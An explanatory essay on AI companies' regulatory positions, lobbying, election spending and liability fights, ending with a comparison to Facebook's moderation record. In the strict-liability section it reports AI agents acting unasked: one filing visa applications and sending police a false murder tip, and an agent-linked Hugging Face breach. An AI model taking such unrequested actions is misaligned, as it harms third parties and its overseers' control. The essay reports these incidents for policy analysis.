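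Anthropic instead asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that had lost many staff, to have strong roles in testing models for security risks. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Neither request would have restricted Anthropic much, and it did not ask for a law on its own conduct. Microsoft published only its views on chip exports, and Meta did not publicise its reply.

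Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never became law. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium that year, Microsoft's lobbyists pushed for one, and Anthropic opposed it.

The table compares what the companies' leaders said in general with the positions they took on particular proposals.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and Microsoft |
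|---|---|---|---|
| General call | Altman asks for licences for the most powerful models, 2023 | Amodei asks for "an urgent policy response", 2023 | Google's Pichai calls AI "too important not to regulate", 2023; Microsoft's Smith wants a licensing agency, 2023; Meta's Zuckerberg says Congress should "engage", 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to soften the rules on general-purpose models | Not known to have lobbied against them | All three lobbied against them |
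| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | "Support If Amended", then cautiously favourable | Google opposed it unless amended; Meta registered concerns |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Opposed | Supported | Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the version that became law | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Trade groups representing all three opposed it |
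| Pre-emption, 2025 | Asked for it, with a voluntary framework | Opposed a moratorium on state laws | Google and Meta supported it; lobbyists for Microsoft worked for it |

### Election spending

The AI industry spent far more on the November 2026 midterm elections than on lobbying. By late September, AI companies and a few of their executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate.

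The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported. (The couple also gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.)

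A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's super PAC, Public First Action. That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little on policy.

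After that, the spending became more cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis also traced more than $30 million that Leading the Future had moved through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

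Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed also lost. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

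That total covers only Congress. In 2025, Meta set up its own groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and said it would put tens of millions of dollars into each. They work on state elections, and state legislators write the bills that Meta's trade groups oppose.

Donations to candidates show a donor's position better than a lobbying report does, because candidates take sides. Anthropic's money went to candidates who support the policies Amodei says he wants. Critics interpret this differently, and James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Both interpretations could be true, but neither suggests that Anthropic was secretly working against its own call for regulation.

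Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's requests to lawmakers. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act, yet Brockman, its president, helped fund a campaign against one of the law's authors. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements while Leading the Future, the network he donated to, was still raising money to promote light regulation. The Brockmans made the donations, not the company, and OpenAI and the network both want a national standard. But a legislator deciding whether to oppose OpenAI will probably give more weight to an $8.1 million campaign than to a statement of support. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

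### Wanting predictable rules

In 2026 some executives began asking for formal rules for a reason that had little to do with safety. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Ten days later the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Later that month officials pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 government-approved partners.

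None of this was based on an AI safety law. One senior AI executive told Politico the process was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser under Biden, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based" and thought it was far more damaging to companies than anything Biden had planned. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were legitimate but its response was probably excessive.

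The AI industry had given heavily to elect Trump, expecting him to leave AI alone, but now it wanted a procedure. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework" and would accept either an executive order or a statute.

A company might prefer a law to the improvised system even if both cost it the same. Suppose each week of delay to a new model costs Larkfield $1 million. Under the improvised system, there is a one-in-four chance that officials will block the model for 16 weeks, so the expected cost is $4 million. A law requiring four weeks of testing for every model also costs $4 million, but Larkfield can plan a launch around that known wait, unlike a possible 16-week block.

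Such a request is weak evidence that a company wants strict regulation. A four-week test that every model passes would be as predictable as a rigorous one, so a company that only wants certainty has no reason to ask for a strict rule. It may not want a binding rule either. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the industry expected the government to return to the voluntary review it had first announced, and Altman was lobbying against mandatory approval that month.

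Amodei's proposal doesn't fit this motive well, because he published it shortly before the export controls and asked for a power to block his own company's models. OpenAI's September request to Congress fits it better because it came after the Sol restrictions, though by then the Hugging Face hack had also given OpenAI a safety reason to ask.

The improvised system also made companies' public positions less reliable. Industry representatives said they were afraid to press the White House because it might respond with more export controls. One adviser to the labs compared it to "walking on eggshells". A company that said little about federal rules after June may have been afraid to say more.

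### Does supporting regulation mean supporting every bill?

Companies have a good answer to the charge that the table shows hypocrisy. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before Congress alone, and nobody could sensibly support them all. Larkfield could want a national reporting standard and still oppose a state bill that fined it for missing an attacker but not for wrongly reporting a novelist. A company that believes in testing before release can reasonably think that a particular test is useless, or that California is the wrong place to run it.

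The defence works if the company can name a version of the bill it would accept, and supports that version when it gets the chance. "Support If Amended" and "Oppose Unless Amended" both meet the first condition. Anthropic partly met the second when it told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth having, although it had called for an urgent response a year before and could have hedged less.

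In 2024, OpenAI objected to California's SB 1047, saying that Congress should do the regulating. When the White House asked for ideas a few months later, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that had no binding rules and would override state laws. Its objection to SB 1047 might have been sincere, but it passed up an opportunity to ask for the federal law it had said it preferred.

Since then OpenAI's public and recorded positions have moved closer together, though its president still spends money in support of lighter rules. In September 2026 the company endorsed four California bills and asked Congress for mandatory requirements.

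Anthropic has come closest to asking for the same thing in both places. It supported the bills it said it would support, opposed the moratorium and funded candidates who agree with it. But although Amodei told senators in 2023 that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary, until June 2026 the company mostly backed narrower laws that required disclosure.

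Meta has been consistent in a different way, because it never asked for much. Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards, and Meta has since spent more than any other technology company on lobbying and set up groups to elect its allies. Google's position has also been fairly steady, if the second half of Pichai's remark, that AI is "too important not to regulate well", was his main point. It wants national rules on uses of AI and no liability for developers when others misuse it. Neither company can claim its calls for regulation show a willingness to accept limits on itself.

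Microsoft is harder to judge. Smith asked for a licensing agency in 2023, while the company lobbied against the EU's rules and belonged to a trade group that opposed the RAISE Act. In December 2026, he asked for the government to have the power to halt releases, which went further than anything the company had backed before. Whether Microsoft means it will become clearer when a senator introduces the bill and lobbyists negotiate which provisions are mandatory.

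## Who pays for harm under the laws companies support

Lobbyists negotiate over who will pay for harm as well as who must prevent it. Legislators can shift liability more completely than they can shift blame or the duty to prevent harm, because one sentence in a bill can end a victim's lawsuit. A useful question about any law a company supports is whether people injured by its product could still make the company pay.

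In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills on this question in Illinois.

### The shield that OpenAI backed

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), in February. The bill would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". It was "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Cutinello (2026) in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*.

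To count as a critical harm, an event had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help would not qualify, however many people died. The shield would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits or the attack that Larkfield missed.

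The shield did not cover intentional or reckless harm. To qualify, a developer had to follow its published safety protocol up to the model's release and then report its test results. OpenAI had probably done most of this already. A developer would also count as compliant if it had a similar protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

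The words "prior to the release" matter because companies mostly enforce usage policies after release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm once people were using the model, but the shield did not depend on the developer doing that monitoring. A company could cut its monitoring the week after launch and would lose the shield only if a court found that reckless.

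Most injury lawsuits turn on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable company would take. Recklessness is much harder to prove, because the victim must usually show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove any fault. Suppose someone uses Larkfield's model to make a nerve agent that seriously injures 150 people, and a court values each injury at $2 million. What Larkfield owes depends on the standard:

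| What Larkfield did before release | Negligence | SB 3444 | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully and missed a flaw that nobody could have found | $0 | $0 | $300 million |
| Left out an obvious test that its protocol had never promised | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| Ignored staff who warned that the model would help make nerve agents | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |

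The bill would have changed only the middle row, but carelessness of that kind is probably more common than ignoring a clear warning. Oddly, the threshold also means that the careless Larkfield would owe $198 million under ordinary law for injuring 99 people, but nothing for injuring 100.

### The arguments over the shield

According to PPC Land (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". These are reasons to want safety reports and similar rules in every state, but they don't explain why victims should go without compensation. Illinois could have required the same reports without changing liability.

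A better argument for some kind of liability shield is that a single catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth, and investors may avoid a business that faces such a risk. Congress accepted a version of this argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes after an accident. In exchange, nuclear companies fund insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They also need a government licence to run a reactor. SB 3444 required neither insurance nor a licence.

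The bill required developers to publish only if they wanted the liability shield, and the rest could ignore it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter bills, called this "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind. Both spoke to Munis (2026) for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

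Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That somewhat overstates the bill's protection for developers, because reckless developers would still have been liable and ordinary law would still have covered smaller harms.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. People might have answered differently if the question had mentioned the safety reports. By mid-April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief for developers.

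### Anthropic's bill and the compromise

Anthropic backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider. It contained no clause giving injured children or their parents a new right to compensation, although Munis described it as making developers liable for serious harm to children.

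The penalties for chatbot providers were small. Larkfield's second readings cost $1 million a year. If it promised them in its safety plan and then dropped them, the state would have to win the maximum penalty 20 times a year to cancel out the savings.

SB 3261's duties were much stronger than its penalties. A large developer could not have released or used a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe, even if its own plan allowed it. Chatbot providers would have had to publish a plan for protecting children and report a child's death or injury within 15 days. Because the bill left existing law alone, a family could still have sued for negligence and used a breach of the bill's duties as evidence. The competing bill took away some victims' right to sue, while SB 3261 gave them no new right but might have made their existing cases easier to prove.

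Neither bill became law. SB 3261 had seven co-sponsors by the end of February, including one Republican, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). But in May its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, backed SB 315 instead, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) does not identify who drew the red lines. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supported SB 315, had hired lobbyists in the state capital. SB 315 did not include the requirements on chatbots and children, though a House bill that Anthropic supported still contained similar ones.

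SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July after only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, does not shield developers from liability. It gives victims no right to sue over a violation of the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws untouched. OpenAI therefore supported a law that left it as exposed to lawsuits as before. Its support for SB 3444 remains the clearest case of a developer asking legislators to shift part of its responsibility onto the people a catastrophe would injure. Its support for SB 315 a month later shows that it would accept regulation without such a shield.

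### When the user broke the terms

A company can also try to shift liability without a new law by pointing to its own usage policy. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a note.

In its formal answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and its rules prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

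Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act. The parents also alleged that, before Adam died, OpenAI had weakened its instructions to the model on suicide so that it would continue conversations it had once refused. If that is right, OpenAI loosened the rule for its own product while keeping a strict rule for users.

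When a company raises such a defence in its answer, the judge or jury usually considers it later, with the evidence. OpenAI's argument has limited force under the general law. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is good evidence that it foresaw people doing so. Citing a usage policy can therefore weaken a company's defence. A jury may still assign part of the fault to the user, which reduces what the company pays.

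The contract itself may be a weak defence against a teenager's claim. Californian law lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can usually cancel them instead.

Companies have tried to enforce such contracts anyway. In September 2025 a mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot company Character.AI had pushed her family's case into private arbitration. She said the company argued that her son had accepted its terms at 15 and that they limited its liability to $100. In a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge let product liability claims against the company go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so those cases produced no verdict on how far a chatbot maker is responsible.

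Blaming the user is more reasonable when the user is a business with its own lawyers than when it is a 16-year-old who ticked a box. Another Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would have made a company that uses an AI system liable as if it were the developer if it caused harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to an express warranty. If a hospital uses a chatbot to prescribe drugs although the developer has told it in writing that the chatbot isn't fit for that, the hospital should pay at least part of the cost, because it knew the limit and could have bought something else.

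Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care for children. Chatbot companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly walk back voluntary commitments. A duty of care would also weaken a company's defence that a young user broke its rules, because the company would have to plan for teenagers who break them.

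### When the company broke its own promise

The law can also hold developers to what they publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

Illinois copied the approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lets a developer change its framework, even to withdraw a promise, but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine for breaking a framework is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the first fine could cost them no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers may worry more about public embarrassment, or about a lawyer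 using the violation in a negligence case.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for hacking, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

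A law that enforces companies' promises gives them a reason to write vague ones, because vague promises are hard to break. SB 3261 would have addressed this by requiring a yearly auditor to report any place where a company's plan was too unclear to tell whether the company had complied. In the May text of SB 315, the auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, but doesn't have to flag unclear promises.

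These laws also don't cover most of what a usage policy forbids. They address catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Illinois requires developers to disclose any general restrictions on how people may use a model when they release it, but doesn't require them to enforce those restrictions. If OpenAI stopped reviewing accounts that discuss school shootings, it probably wouldn't violate either state's law.

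The Federal Trade Commission can go further because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers a company's claims about its product. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. The company paid no fine but had to accept independent monitoring of its privacy practices for 20 years.

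The FTC could use the same power against companies that break promises about enforcement. Suppose Larkfield tells parents that a trained person reads every conversation its software flags for violence, and then cuts staff until reviewers read only 60% of them. Parents who chose Larkfield for that reason would have a good claim that it misled them. If Larkfield had written that it "may" review flagged conversations, the FTC would have a much weaker case.

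In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

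A subpoena lets officials compare what a company published with its internal records, which outsiders can seldom do, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The investigation could also discourage openness, because a company that publishes little about its safeguards gives the FTC fewer statements to check. State laws that require publication reduce that incentive, so the two kinds of law work better together.

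### Strict liability

Under all these laws, a victim must still prove that a company was careless, dishonest or worse. Strict liability would remove that burden. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it to the rules for owning a tiger. In many places, the owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone, even if they took precautions. American law applies similar rules to oil spills and nuclear accidents.

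Kahn attributes the growing interest in strict liability partly to incidents in which companies' own AI agents did things nobody had asked for. One of Anthropic's agents filled in visa applications on State Department forms and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The harm was slight, but Anthropic took months to tell the governments involved. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any such incidents and help repair the damage. Companies had to help whether or not they had been careless, so the order was close to strict liability, but it didn't require a lawsuit.

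When an agent acts on its own, no user has broken the terms, so the developer can't cite its usage policy. A victim might still struggle to prove negligence if nobody expected the behaviour. The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026) reports that legal scholars expect applying existing law to be messy, although a company would clearly be responsible in some cases, for example if its executives understood the predicted risks. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite for large catastrophes, because it specifically covered models that acted without meaningful human intervention.

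Strict liability also helps victims who can't get a company's internal records. Under it, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would not need OpenAI's internal messages to prove that its managers were careless, because carelessness would not have to be proved. They would still have to prove that ChatGPT helped cause the deaths.

One of the three drawbacks Kahn lists is that strict liability might not work, and the most likely reason is that companies can't pay more than they have. Suppose Larkfield is worth $2 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $50 million a year, but Larkfield can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would cut the public's expected harm by $25 million a year but Larkfield's expected loss by only $1 million,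 so Larkfield wouldn't buy it.

Character.AI had far less money than that. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and in December Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform. Buyers in bankruptcy sales can usually leave the old company's debts behind, so the chatbots may keep running while the families compete with other creditors for the money.

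Compulsory insurance would help with this. If Larkfield had to insure against the whole $50 billion and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the premium would be about $50 million a year. The safeguard would then save Larkfield $25 million, more than twice its cost. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had examined OpenAI's Pentagon contract, told Politico that an insurance requirement would push insurers to work out realistic estimates of the risks. Nobody knows whether the chance of such a loss is one in 1,000 or one in 50, and few insurers would offer $50 billion of cover based on a guess. Weil, who favours more liability for developers, warned that the government should not cover the largest losses, as it might under a nuclear-style scheme, unless it also regulates AI as closely as it regulates reactors.

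The second drawback Kahn describes is that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. If a developer had to pay for all the harm people did with copies it couldn't monitor, it would probably stop publishing its models' weights. Some people would welcome that, but universities and small companies that rely on such models would lose them.

The third is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. If Larkfield had to pay whenever a law firm misused its model, it might prefer to sell legal advice itself so it could supervise the work. Strict liability could then leave a few AI companies controlling more of the economy.

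The second and third drawbacks arise from making developers pay for what other people do with their models. A narrower rule could make a developer strictly liable only for harm its own agents do during its own training, testing and research. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's false murder tip, but not harm that other people do with published weights or as paying customers. It would also give a company that can't yet predict its agents' behaviour a direct financial reason to contain them.

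## What happened when social media companies asked for regulation

The liability shield that OpenAI backed in Illinois had a precedent in social media. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), proposed that internet companies should keep their legal immunity only if they had good systems for removing unlawful posts. He had been asking governments for new rules since 2019. Facebook has published figures on its own enforcement since 2018, so outsiders can compare its requests with its conduct over a longer period than they can for any AI developer.

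### What Zuckerberg asked for

In March 2019 a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Two weeks later Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. He wanted outside bodies to set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them. He also wanted every major service to report quarterly on how well it removed such content, as Facebook already did. His main reason, which lawmakers had also raised, was that Facebook had too much power over speech. Altman later made a similar argument about unelected executives.

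Congress could have granted only part of this request. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, so an American law could require reports and procedures but could hardly require Facebook to take down lawful opinions. Facebook was therefore likely to be the only enforcer of most of its rules in the United States.

Facebook then took its request to the public, writing in a campaign fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, that it "can't - and shouldn't - do it alone". The Markup (2021) tracked the feeds of about 1,800 Facebook users from November 2020 to August 2021. Only one of the 1,000 most common advertisements came from Facebook, and in it the company said that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulations 25 years earlier. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic researchers, replied that the 1996 law was mostly about telephone and television companies,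 and that Congress had since enacted more than 300 bills related to the internet.

The advertisements told users that the law was out of date, which is roughly what Larkfield's chief executive did at the televised hearing. It is unknown whether users blamed Facebook less as a result.

The 2021 proposal was more specific. Section 230, part of the 1996 law, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, told a House hearing that platforms should have to show that they have adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. A platform with such systems would not be liable for a particular post they missed. A third party would define "adequate", and the definition might depend on a platform's size.

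Critics saw an advantage for Facebook in the rules it requested. eMarketer's *Zuckerberg’s proposed Section 230 reforms would benefit Facebook* pointed out that the company already had the moderation tools it wanted the law to require. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which opposed limits on Section 230, said such limits "could devastate" smaller platforms, according to ETCentric's *Congress Grills Big Tech Executives on Accountability Issues*. The Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony* found other requests for things Facebook was already doing. In 2020, for example, Facebook recommended regular public reports on enforcement, which it already published.

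Scaling the duty to a platform's size would have partly addressed the objection about small firms. But Facebook had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security, so any standard that a small forum could meet would have required nothing new of Facebook.

Still, Zuckerberg offered more than OpenAI did with Illinois's SB 3444, at least on paper. Facebook would have accepted a condition on immunity it already had, whereas the bill would have given developers immunity they didn't have. Congress did not adopt Zuckerberg's proposal, and Facebook kept its immunity without the condition.

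### Enforcement while Facebook was asking

Facebook's published figures for hate speech enforcement rose steeply after 2019. If its calls for regulation had replaced its own efforts, enforcement should have slackened.

| Quarter | Hate speech posts removed from Facebook (millions) |
|---|---|
| January to March 2018 | 2.5 |
| January to March 2020 | 9.6 |
| April to June 2020 | 22.5 |
| January to March 2021 | 25.2 |
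| April to June 2021 | 31.5 |
| January to March 2025 | 3.4 |

The 2018 figure comes from *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (2018) and the 2021 figures from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021), both by Guy Rosen, the Facebook executive in charge of this work. The other figures come from SBS News' *Facebook takes down seven million posts for sharing false coronavirus information* and, for 2025, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

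Better software accounts for much of the rise up to 2021. Facebook was also under pressure from advertisers, who boycotted it in July 2020 over hate speech, and during the boycott it promised to have outsiders audit its figures. So the call for regulation may have had little to do with the improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

### Why removal counts say little about what remains

The number of posts a company removes depends on how much bad content people post, how hard the company looks for it, and how strictly it defines "bad". In the second quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on 16.8 million posts about suicide and self-injury, up from 5.1 million the quarter before. The number rose because Facebook had fixed a technical fault and gone back for posts it had missed.

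A high success rate can mislead too. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, but the company's own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), which drew on documents the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company.

Both figures can be right. Suppose people post a million hateful messages on a social network. The company removes 50,000, and its software found 47,000 of those before any user complained. The company can truthfully announce that its software caught 94% of the hate speech it removed, even though 95% of the hate speech stays up. If it removes 100,000 messages the next year but people post three million, removals have doubled and the number left up has risen from 950,000 to 2.9 million.

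Facebook conceded the point about success rates. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, wrote that the share found by software "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules. Hate speech made up about five in every 10,000 views in mid-2021 and three that autumn, according to Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*.

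Prevalence is the better measure because a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm, and Facebook can reduce a post's audience without deleting it. But even a low prevalence can mean many views. Fortune (2020) reported that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, had calculated from an earlier figure that people could be seeing hate speech on Facebook up to 10 billion times a week.

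The company also measures prevalence by its own rules. If it decides that an insult no longer counts as hate speech, prevalence falls even though users see the same content as before. A change in staff training can also move the number. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise by about half in late 2025 because reviewers had started labelling the samples differently, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

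### The users who got a second review

Facebook's figures also hid the fact that it enforced its rules differently for different people. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed a programme called cross-check, which exempted prominent users from some or all normal enforcement, as Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* recounts. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that Haugen's documents showed the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have removed.

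It was reasonable for Meta to have some form of second review. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even with 99% accuracy it would make a million mistakes daily, and wrongly deleting a head of state's post has larger consequences than wrongly deleting an ordinary user's. After the disclosures, Meta asked the Oversight Board to examine the programme. Meta had set up the Board partly to hear users' appeals, and Zuckerberg had promised such a body in his 2019 article.

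In December 2022 the Board found that Meta had designed cross-check mainly to satisfy business concerns. When a listed user's post broke the rules, it stayed up until reviewers reached a decision, which took more than five days on average. By then most of its audience had probably seen it. Meta also couldn't show that the extra review made its decisions more accurate. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide the most harmful posts while reviewers consider them and publicly mark the accounts of protected politicians and business partners.

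Cross-check is the strongest evidence for critics of Facebook's calls for regulation. While Zuckerberg was asking for common standards to hold every company accountable, Facebook was applying a weaker standard to its most influential users without telling the public. No law or rival prevented Facebook from ending this practice, though losing a celebrity to another network might have hurt the company. The private exceptions that AI developers negotiate to their usage policies could create a similar gap between public rules and practice.

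### The retreat in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and stop scanning most new posts for lesser violations, relying more on users to report them. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributed the decision to fear of retribution from the incoming Trump administration and to frustration with the software's mistakes.

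Meta said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by half, while the prevalence of most kinds of violating content hardly changed. SMEX, a digital rights group, replied that a company that looks for fewer violations will naturally make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, about 91% of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2026 were correct. That figure measures how often Facebook wrongly removes posts, but not how many violating posts it misses.

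Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to measure how much rule-breaking content Meta was missing. They collected nearly eight million comments on American lawmakers' Facebook posts from the six months before and after the change, then used an AI system to identify those that probably broke Meta's current rules. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900.

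Because the same rules were applied to both periods, a change in definitions can't explain the increase, but other changes might. Meta had also begun showing people more political content, according to Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and a new president had taken office. Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That figure covers everything people see on the platform, so it could stay level while comments to politicians got much worse.

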